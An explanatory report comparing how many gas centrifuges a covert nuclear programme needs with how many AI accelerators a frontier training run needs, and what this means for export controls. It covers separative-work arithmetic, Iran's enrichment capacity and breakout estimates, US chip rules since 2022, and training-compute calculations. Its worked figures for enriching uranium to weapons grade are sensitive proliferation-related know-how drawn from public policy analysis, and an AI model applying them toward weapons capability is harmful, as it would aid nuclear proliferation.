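# How Many Centrifuges Make a Bomb, How Many AI Chips Make a Frontier Model: What the Numbers Mean for Export Controls

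## What is being counted, and what counts as enough

Governments restrict the export of both gas centrifuges and AI accelerators. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that slightly raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium gas, and a plant full of them can make either reactor fuel or the material for a nuclear weapon. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. A building full of them can train a model that ranks with the best in the world. One centrifuge or one chip achieves very little, so a government trying to keep these capabilities from a rival cares how many the rival can bring together. A covert weapons programme needs thousands of centrifuges, whereas a leading AI developer trains and runs its models on hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

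That gap affects whether smugglers can deliver enough machines, whether the buyer can hide the finished plant, and what a programme gains if it gets only part of what it wanted. The answers depend on what is counted and what "enough" means, and the nuclear and AI cases differ on both.

### The machines and why governments control them

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5%, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90%. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is called low-enriched, and uranium at 20% or above is called highly enriched. A single centrifuge raises the uranium-235 share only slightly, so operators pipe many together in a cascade, where each stage enriches the output of the one before. Iran's early cascades had 164 or 174 machines each, and a plant grows by adding cascades.

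Governments face a difficulty because the same centrifuges can serve both energy and weapons programmes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that all but ten states have promised in treaties not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those states may still hold nuclear material for energy, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their declared stocks. Supplier governments also require licences to export centrifuges and key parts.

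Accelerators also do repetitive work, training an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers again and again using a very large body of data. A training run at the frontier (the best performance available at the time) would take a single H100 thousands of years, so developers network accelerators into a cluster to work on one run together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that the chips in a cluster usually sit close together in large data centres, because communication over distance reduces efficiency.

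Accelerators are also dual-use, more so than centrifuges, because the chips that run a shopping assistant can also run a military planning tool. When the United States first restricted their sale to China, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave advanced weapons, faster military decision-making and human rights abuses as the reasons. It was published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports.

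### Units of account

The standard measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit, or SWU. The SWU needed for a batch depends on how much enriched uranium comes out, how enriched it is, and how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. AI training is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A centrifuge's capacity is measured in SWU per year, and a chip's in operations per second. Within limits, a programme in either field can use fewer machines for longer. Half as many centrifuges take about twice as long to enrich the same batch, and much the same is true of chips in a training run.

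| | Enriching uranium | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Single machine | Gas centrifuge | Accelerator |
| Machines working together | Cascade | Cluster |
| Total work | SWU | FLOP |
| Capacity | SWU per year | Operations per second, often as H100-equivalents |
| Standard amount of product | Significant quantity: 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No accepted equivalent |

Accelerators vary so much in speed that analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match its computing capacity, rather than counting physical chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling to China by the research group Epoch AI, includes a case involving 400 Nvidia A100s, an older model, which equal only 126 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips by the number of 8-bit operations they can perform each second, and by that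 measure an A100 is worth a little under a third of an H100. The largest case involves about 80,000 chips, roughly half of them newer, faster B200s, and comes to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Comparing a chip count from a court case directly with a laboratory's stock in H100-equivalents can therefore overstate or understate the capacity involved in the case by a factor of two or three.

Dollar figures are less reliable still. Epoch AI estimates that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US rules, before the United States restricted it. That is around 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $82,000 each. The 141,000 H100-equivalents in the largest smuggling case had a manufacturer's price of $2.5 billion, or about $18,000 each. Part of the difference arises because the unit measures only arithmetic speed. According to the Congressional Research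 Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia optimised the H20 for memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory) and for inference (running a finished model). Dollar figures for smuggled chips also depend on which price is used, since resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's.

Court filings and news reports often count servers instead, and a server commonly holds eight accelerators. US regulators set their thresholds and some of their numerical caps in another measure, "total processing performance".

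### Two meanings of "enough"

The amount of material needed for a nuclear weapon does not depend on how many weapons other states build. For inspections, the IAEA uses a benchmark called the significant quantity, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. A particular design might use more or less. Because the requirement does not change with rivals' arsenals, analysts can estimate a state's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce one significant quantity with the centrifuges and uranium it has.

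A frontier model is a model at or near the best performance available at the time, so its definition depends on what rivals have built. If the leading laboratories double their computing power, a challenger whose stock of chips stays the same falls behind, so a number of accelerators that was enough two years ago may be far too few now. US export law briefly contained something like a fixed threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the export of closed models (those whose developers keep the trained parameters private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule.

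The contrast is strong but not absolute. A state that wants to match its neighbour's arsenal also has a moving target, and only the requirement for a first weapon is truly fixed. Some uses of AI also have a fixed threshold. A model that can break into a particular kind of control system is useful to an attacker even if a better model exists elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues list small specialised models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of any policy that works through computing power, along with progress in algorithms and hardware. As algorithms improve, a developer tends to need less computing to reach a fixed threshold of this sort. The number of chips needed to stay at the frontier does not tend to fall in the same way, because the leaders use the better algorithms too.

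The number of chips needed also depends on what they are for. Sastry and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into development and deployment. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, but a laboratory also needs chips for experiments and for the further rounds of training that turn a raw model into a usable product. Deployment means running many copies of the model at once, which takes more chips as the number of users and the amount of work they hand over grow. The chips for one training run, for a whole laboratory and for serving the public are therefore three separate totals, and published comparisons do not always distinguish them. Epoch AI, for instance, compares its median estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents, with the US laboratory xAI's entire stock at the time. This comparison does not show that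 anyone in China could use the smuggled chips for a single training run, which would require one developer to own or control them and to network them together.

Chips are needed to run a model as well as to train it, whereas the owner of enriched uranium can switch off the centrifuges and keep the weapon. But a model is a file and can be copied, unlike 25 kg of uranium-235. Sastry and colleagues class trained models, along with data and algorithms, as goods that are easy to share and that one person's use does not deplete. A state that steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has released, avoids the cost of training and needs only the chips to run it.

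### US chip controls since 2022

The controls on centrifuges are decades old and fairly stable, while those on AI chips date from October 7, 2022, and have changed direction more than once. The first rules required a licence to export high-performance chips to China and restricted the equipment for making them. They covered Nvidia's two leading accelerators, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips in these versions from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

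In October 2023 the United States tightened the thresholds to catch these versions. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect that November. It introduced thresholds for a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is performance relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits.

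On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that exports of the H20 chip to China would need a licence. Nvidia (2025) gave that date in its quarterly results, along with a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. (The Congressional Research Service's timeline places the control in May.) By August the Bureau had approved H20 sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. China's regulators then raised security concerns about the chip, and Epoch AI notes that China later restricted its import.

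A larger relaxation followed on January 15, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and a ceiling tied to the volume of American sales. One stated aim was that the buyer's computing capabilities should not exceed those of the United States. This aim defines "enough" relative to American capabilities, which fits poorly with the reasons given in 2022. Those concerned particular military and police uses that a country might well manage with fewer chips than America has.

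US approval has not led to steady chip sales to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in one quarter and then stopped shipping them, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported from the company's earnings call on November 17, 2026. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next quarterly forecast.

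Most recently, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to five third countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It describes them as presenting a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that legally sold goods are redirected to a forbidden buyer. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the Bureau receives the required reports. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

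The same rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Before the rule, by Epoch AI's reading of the controls in April 2026, Chinese customers could generally rent computing power abroad, with some restrictions on users and uses. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), considers some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable. Rented chips make the counting harder because a Chinese developer may be using accelerators that never entered China, and an estimate of smuggled hardware will not include them. A centrifuge plant cannot offer a comparable remote service, since someone has to ship the uranium in and out.

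### Where the nuclear comparison comes from

Researchers had already used nuclear arms control as a case study for AI when Baker examined verification, meaning how states check that others are keeping an agreement. Baker reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each group had no known major failure. An earlier system for policing the spread of weapons did much worse. Its inspectors concentrated on the sites that states declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. Baker concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. The preparation would include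 secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets.

Sastry and colleagues start from the hardware and include an appendix on "The Compute-Uranium Analogy". They argue that computing power is a good point of control for four reasons. It is detectable, because large clusters need big data centres and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object. It is quantifiable, and its supply chain runs through very few companies.

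Both arguments are weaker when applied to export controls. Baker's best results come from treaties whose members agreed to declare what they had and let inspectors in, and a country subject to export controls has made no such promise about its chips. The claim that computing power is easy to measure holds for a chip on a test bench or in a declared data centre, but the uncertainty is much larger for hardware that its owners conceal. Epoch AI's 90% range for the total smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The scale has also changed since Baker and Sastry and colleagues wrote about AI development that used thousands of specialised chips, which is about the number of centrifuges in a covert weapons programme.

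## How many centrifuges it takes to supply a nuclear weapon

The usual figure of some thousands of centrifuges comes from dividing the work needed to enrich one weapon's worth of uranium by the work one machine does in a year. Physics determines the work needed once the operator has chosen a starting material and how much uranium-235 to leave in the waste. A machine's output is harder to establish. Analysts' estimates for one Iranian model have differed by a factor of more than four, and the most powerful centrifuge ever built does several hundred times as much work as that model.

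### The separative work formula

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, the feed, and sends out two streams. The product contains a larger share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the waste, or tails, contains a smaller one. Separative work measures how much sorting the plant has done. The formula, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) give it in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, is:

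SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. V is the value function, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and V measures how well separated the two isotopes are in a kilogram of uranium. V is zero for a mixture that is half uranium-235 and half uranium-238, and it rises as the mixture approaches either pure form. The formula multiplies V by mass for everything that leaves the plant, adds the results, and subtracts the same product for what went in. V has no units, so the result is in kilograms, but it measures effort rather than an amount of uranium.

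All the uranium fed in comes out as either product or waste, and so does all the uranium-235. Each kilogram of product therefore requires (p − w) / (f − w) kilograms of feed, where p, f and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, feed and waste.

Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235), enriches the product to 90% and leaves 0.3% in the tails. Each kilogram of product takes about 218 kg of feed and leaves 217 kg of tails. The work per kilogram of product is 1.8 (product) + 1,253.8 (tails) − 1,062.6 (feed), or 193 SWU. One significant quantity, or 27.8 kg of uranium at this enrichment, takes about 5,400 SWU and 6 tonnes of natural uranium.

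Published figures differ from this one mostly because they are calculated for different tails. An operator who leaves more uranium-235 in the waste needs more uranium but less separative work. The Washington Institute, using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, gives 170 SWU per kilogram for tails of 0.4%, or about 4,700 SWU for a significant quantity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* gives 6,400 SWU, about the formula's result for tails of 0.2%.

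Analysts also disagree about how much uranium a weapon needs. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) assumes 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, including losses in manufacture, which lowers the work for one weapon to about 4,000 SWU. Two analysts can therefore calculate breakout times for the same plant that differ by half without either making a mistake.

### What one machine does in a year

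Iran built its first plants with the IR-1, a copy of an early Pakistani design that it obtained on the black market. Analysts commonly estimated that each IR-1 produced about 2 SWU a year. At that rate, supplying the 5,400 SWU needed to make one significant quantity a year from natural uranium would take about 2,700 machines.

Iran's machines performed below that level. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (2012), which Lincy and Milhollin later updated, estimates their performance from Iran's production. Over 111 days in late 2011 and early 2012, Iran made an estimated 580 kg of low-enriched uranium gas with an average of about 7,250 machines. This took about 1,416 SWU, or 0.64 SWU per machine per year. At this rate, a significant quantity takes about 8,400 machines.

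Estimates of the IR-1's output have ranged from about 0.5 to 2.3 SWU, with some higher still. The 2.3 figure comes from *More Fun With SWU* (2006), a post by the analyst Jeffrey Lewis on the blog Arms Control Wonk. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said that 48,000 centrifuges could make 30 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5% a year, using ten kilograms of feed for each kilogram of product. Lewis used this ratio to calculate the tails and then the separative work, which he divided by the number of machines. His result fell within the range of 1 to 3 SWU that Marvin Miller of MIT had given for machines of this type. The analysts David Albright and Corey Hinderstein had put the figure closer to 3.

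FAS made its estimate in 2009, after President Obama revealed that Iran was secretly building the enrichment plant now known as Fordow, near the city of Qom. It used IAEA reports on the centrifuges Iran was already running to estimate that each had a capacity of roughly 0.5 SWU a year. At that rate, the 3,000 machines expected at the new plant, according to news reports, would have needed more than four years to enrich enough natural uranium for one weapon.

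The high and low estimates measure different things. Lewis calculated what Iranian officials expected their machines to do, whereas FAS and the Wisconsin Project looked at what the plant produced. Albright and Hinderstein had suggested that impurities in Iran's uranium gas could interfere with the machines, which is one possible reason for a gap. The production figures are better evidence of what Iran achieved, but they are still uncertain. The Wisconsin Project knew only that between 6,000 and 8,500 machines had been running, and that range alone allows for anything from 0.55 to 0.78 SWU. Using production data up to 2016, Lincy and Milhollin settled on 0.8.

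Producing one significant quantity a year takes 10,700 centrifuges if each delivers 0.5 SWU a year, or 2,300 if each delivers 2.3 SWU. A government assessing a plant with a production record can use the lower output, but it would be rash to assume that the operator of a hidden plant with no record will do as badly as Iran did in 2009.

### Newer models

Iran's later centrifuges changed the number of machines needed far more than any dispute over the IR-1 did. *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), published on the Wisconsin Project's Iran Watch website, lists the capacity and number of each model at Iran's declared sites in late May 2025. The last column below divides 5,400 SWU by each machine's capacity.

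| Model | SWU per year | Installed | Producing enriched uranium | Machines for one significant quantity a year, from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | about 0.8 | 7,260 | 7,260 | about 6,700 |
| IR-2m | 4–5 | 7,060 | 5,666 | 1,100–1,300 |
| IR-4 | 4–5 | 4,321 | 2,489 | 1,100–1,300 |
| IR-6 | 6–10 | 3,256 | 2,552 | 540–890 |

Including a few dozen experimental machines, about 22,000 centrifuges were installed and about 18,000 were enriching uranium. The old IR-1s made up 40% of the machines enriching uranium but provided only about a tenth of the capacity.

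The upper figure for the IR-6 comes from Iranian claims, and a difference in units may explain part of the gap. Iran Watch notes that Iranian officials may count the mass of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, instead of the mass of the uranium in it, which would make their figures 1.47 times as large. Dividing Iran's claimed 10 SWU by 1.47 gives 6.8, close to the 6.6 that Lincy and Milhollin infer from how Iran used the machines at Fordow in 2022.

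Iran's best machines are still weak by commercial standards. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist John Holdren (May 2026), gives a typical modern centrifuge in the United States or Europe a capacity of 50 SWU a year, so little more than a hundred would supply a significant quantity. Miller's table lists a very large American design at 300 SWU, which would bring the number below twenty. The figure of "thousands of centrifuges" therefore applies to a programme using early, copied technology.

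Fueling a power reactor takes much more enrichment than making a weapon. Holdren calculates that enriching the fuel for one large reactor takes about 146,000 SWU a year, as much work as producing 27 significant quantities. He puts the capacity of Iran's whole enrichment industry before the strikes at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to supply the country's one power reactor, at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel, but many times what a first weapon required. Any plant of a sensible commercial size is big enough to make weapons material, so an exporter cannot remove the risk by licensing only plants of that size.

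### Starting from enriched uranium

All the counts so far assume the operator starts with natural uranium. An operator who already has enriched uranium needs far fewer machines. The next table gives the number of machines needed to produce one significant quantity at 90% in a year, calculated from the formula with 0.3% tails throughout.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work | Machines at 0.8 SWU | Machines at 4 SWU |
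|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 6,100 kg | 5,400 SWU | 6,700 | 1,300 |
| 3.5% | 780 kg | 2,000 SWU | 2,500 | 500 |
| 20% | 130 kg | 510 SWU | 640 | 130 |
| 60% | 42 kg | 130 SWU | 160 | 30 |

An operator in a hurry with plenty of 3.5% uranium can use less separative work than the second row shows by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. Raising the tails to 0.7% cuts the work to about 1,500 SWU, and FAS calculates 1,328 SWU at 1%. This requires a larger stock, since 1% tails use up almost a tonne of low-enriched uranium for each significant quantity.

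For 60% uranium, Lincy and Milhollin give 96 SWU per weapon, and a later Iran Watch analysis comes to 112. Both figures are for 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and the difference again comes from the tails. Both analyses treat Iran's stock as enriched to 54%, because the IAEA describes it only as enriched "up to" 60%. The smallest machine counts in the table are arithmetic results more than plans for a plant, because in practice the smallest step is one whole cascade.

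Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 5% uranium-235 takes more work than going from 5% to 90%, because the plant must remove far more uranium-238. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant could remove only uranium-238, it would have to take away 860 atoms before those 7 made up 5% of what was left. Reaching 60% would mean removing another 128, and going from there to 90% only about 4 more. A real plant loses some uranium-235 in its waste, but its machines also have much less gas to process as enrichment rises.

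According to Holdren, 71% of the work of enriching uranium to 93% is done by the time it reaches 5%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and 97% is done by the time it reaches 60%. Iran's stock of about 440 kg at 60% represents some 55,000 SWU of past work, and Holdren calculates that raising all of it to 93% would take only about 1,500 more.

Enriched uranium is in effect stored centrifuge work, and it outlasts the machines that did it, so a limit on centrifuges alone leaves out part of a country's capacity to make a weapon. In February 2012, by the Wisconsin Project's figures, Iran was running 8,808 centrifuges at 0.64 SWU a year each, for a total of about 5,600 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, they would have needed almost a year to make a significant quantity, the IAEA's yardstick for a weapon. But Iran also had 3.8 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5%, and the Wisconsin Project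 estimated that the same machines could turn part of it into material for a first weapon in less than two months. The estimate assumed a smaller weapon than the IAEA's yardstick does, but most of the time saved came from starting with enriched uranium.

### The breakout cases of 2008

Wood and colleagues used two plants to show what a breakout might look like. One had 1,968 first-generation centrifuges, in 12 cascades of 164, and the other had 5,904, in 36 cascades. In each case the operator aimed to produce uranium enriched to at least 90%, starting from either natural uranium or a stock already enriched to 3.5%.

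Using natural uranium and its existing piping, the larger plant would make about 40 kg a year, or between one and two significant quantities. If the operator first re-piped part of the plant, which could take weeks or months, it would make more than 90 kg a year. The smaller plant would make proportionally less, about 13 kg a year, or 30 kg after re-piping, which is barely one significant quantity at best.

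With uranium enriched to 3.5% as feed, the smaller plant could make 90 kg a year, or about three significant quantities, and the larger one about 270 kg, or about ten. The smaller plant, with a third of the machines, would thus match what the larger one could make at best from natural uranium.

Wood and colleagues had another reason to consider the natural-uranium case less credible. Most of the enrichment work in that case goes into making low-enriched uranium, which a state can do openly under inspection, as reactor fuel, before it breaks any promise. A state planning a breakout would therefore do that part first. To remove this head start, they proposed storing enriched uranium away from the plant, in a chemical form that centrifuges cannot use directly. They warned that the measure would work only for small plants, because a state with a large plant could break out quickly even from natural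 uranium.

The yields in these cases look high compared with Iran's record. At tails of 0.3 to 0.4%, 5,904 machines would each need to produce 2.6 to 2.9 SWU a year to make 90 kg a year from natural uranium. At the 0.8 SWU that Iran's IR-1s averaged, the same plant would make about 24 kg a year, just short of a significant quantity. The smaller plant on 3.5% feed would make between 22 and 33 kg, depending on the tails. The cases are better evidence of how feed and piping affect output than of what Iran could have done in 2008. The Wisconsin Project estimates that Iran was only just accumulating enough low-enriched uranium for one weapon at that time.

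Dividing SWU by output per machine gives the minimum number of centrifuges. The formula assumes that the plant never mixes streams of different enrichment, which would undo some of its work. Real plants do some mixing, and machines break down. The same machines with the same feed produced either 40 or 90 kg depending on how the operator connected them.

### Iran before the strikes

By May 2025 Iran had far more enrichment capacity than the plants of 2008. At the outputs per machine that Lincy and Milhollin assume, its 18,000 working centrifuges could supply about 55,000 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, that would be enough for ten significant quantities a year, or one every five weeks.

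Iran did not need to start from natural uranium. In mid-May its stock included 408.6 kg enriched to up to 60%, 274.5 kg to up to 20%, and 5,508.8 kg to up to 5%. Lincy and Milhollin estimated that the machines at Natanz and Fordow could make enough weapons-grade uranium for five weapons in about a week. That estimate is a theoretical minimum that assumes every machine runs continuously, and it covers only enrichment. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a working device, and Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year for that stage.

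The IAEA estimates that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had grown to 440.9 kg when Israel began bombing on June 13, 2025. According to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), this is enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriches it further. Holdren assumes a little less material per weapon and estimates 11 to 14. The IAEA also said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, and Iran maintains that its nuclear programme is peaceful.

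### What is left of the machines

Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran during the 12-day campaign of June 2025. The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). That is essentially every machine installed at the declared sites. The Institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

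Iran Watch was less sure that all the machines were beyond use. Many centrifuges in a bombed plant fail because they lose power suddenly while spinning, but nearly 4,000 of Iran's advanced machines were installed but not running, so some of those might be salvageable. Iran may also have machines that it never installed. The IAEA has been unable to monitor its centrifuge production since early 2021, and in that time Iran installed more than 13,000 advanced machines at declared sites. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran had made 10% more than it installed, it would have over 1,300 in storage. That figure illustrates how much is unknown, and no one has reported seeing such a store.

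For the first time in over 15 years, the Institute for Science and International Security published no breakout estimate. It said that one would have required "unsubstantiated speculation" about surviving centrifuges and accessible uranium, as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Five months after the strikes, its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* still listed the number of centrifuges built but never installed as an open question.

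The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, and again struck nuclear facilities. The Jerusalem Post reported in mid-2026 that both campaigns had badly damaged Iran's ability to build new centrifuges, but that even Israel may not know how many machines remain. On October 27 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no activity to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). This is reassuring about the bombed plants, but it is little evidence of whether Iran has a plant elsewhere.

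One candidate is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025, the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day and have never seen it. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and told member states on November 13, 2026 that it was "increasingly concerned" (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

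### Why the 60% stock matters more than the count

The uranium probably survived. According to UN News (2026), Grossi said in April 2026 that inspectors had sealed about 440 kg on their last visit and needed to check that it was still there. They have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute that 265 to 287 kg is buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg may be at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranian personnel can still reach the Isfahan material.

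Iran Watch calculated the shortest time a small secret plant would need to enrich enough uranium for five weapons from such a stock, counting from when the plant was ready to run. It assumed the plant used a mixture of IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges.

| Starting material | Total work | 3,132 machines | 1,566 machines | 1,044 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 560 SWU | 15 days | 29 days | 45 days |
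| Up to 5% | 5,987 SWU | 153 days | 305 days | 473 days |
| Natural | 19,464 SWU | 496 days | 992 days | 1,535 days |

The largest of these plants would be about the size Iran originally intended for Fordow. Cutting the number of machines to a third triples the time, but starting with natural uranium instead of 60% uranium multiplies it by about 35. So destroying most of a country's centrifuges achieves less than it seems to if the country can still get to its highly enriched uranium. Removing only the 60% uranium would increase the time the largest plant needs from about two weeks to five months, because before the strikes Iran also held more than enough uranium enriched to up to 5% to use instead. The plant would need more than a year only if Iran had lost its low-enriched uranium too.

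Holdren also calculates that with 1% of its old machines, some 200 centrifuges, and a quarter of the 60% stock, Iran could produce about 70 kg of uranium enriched to 93% in four and a half months, enough for three weapons. This assumes that the 200 machines could do at least 1,000 SWU a year between them. But by Holdren's own estimate of Iran's total capacity, an average 1% of the machines would do 600 to 1,000 SWU a year, and the job could take seven and a half months. If the surviving machines were all IR-1s, it would take more than two years. The time depends as much on which machines survived as on how many, and outsiders do not know either.

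By October 2026 the US government was demanding a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war, though Murphy notes that it was unclear what this meant. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that in November Iran raised the prospect of enriching to 90%.

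## How many accelerators it takes to train a frontier model

The number of accelerators needed, like the number of centrifuges, is the total work divided by the work one machine can do in the time available. The largest training runs of 2026 probably took around 10^27 FLOP. A developer would need about 325,000 Nvidia H100s to do that much computation in 90 days. OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 chips from the generation before the H100.

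A leading laboratory has far more chips than any one training run needs. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and probably only a small part of that capacity went to the final training runs of the models it released.

### The training arithmetic

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, the model receives text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the chips adjust the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

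Training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, and only those count towards training compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

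The number of chips follows from the total:

Chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, it is 9.89 × 10^14. Utilisation is the share of that peak a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

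At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require about 21,000 H100s over the same period. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 325,000, but that number depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions for a run of 10^27 FLOP | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 325,000 |
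| The same, but 20% utilisation | 650,000 |
| The same as the first row, but 180 days | 160,000 |
| The same as the first row, but 8-bit arithmetic | 160,000 |
| The same as the first row, but GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip | 130,000 |
| GB200s, 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation, 180 days | 32,000 |

The highest and lowest counts differ by a factor of twenty, far more than analysts' estimates of the IR-1 centrifuge did. The GB200 rows use the conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which counts one GB200 as 2.53 H100s. The counts in the 8-bit rows are slightly too low, because chips that do arithmetic faster spend more of their time idle until data arrives. The lower precision of 8-bit arithmetic can also make training unstable, although DeepSeek used it for much of V3's training.

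Export controls that limit the speed of links between chips can raise the number a developer needs by lowering utilisation, even if the chips' peak speed stays the same. The H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links, and it also moves data to and from its memory more slowly. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of only 15 to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800. At 25%, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 520,000 H800s instead of 325,000 H100s.

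A developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, as an enrichment plant can with fewer centrifuges, but only up to a point. A developer that trains for a year may release a model that rivals have already overtaken, while one that starts later can use better algorithms and cheaper chips. Epoch AI calculates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, that growth could slow after 2027, or developers could compensate by using more chips for each run.

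### The largest runs

Leading laboratories rarely publish how much computing they used to train their models, so the figure for 2026 is partly guesswork. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic used around 10^27 FLOP to train Claude Mythos, based on the company's overall supply of computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's jump in capability, quotes the guess and notes that it roughly matches what Epoch AI's long-term trend would predict. The match is only weak support for the guess, because an industry-wide trend can't show how much computing Anthropic used for one model.

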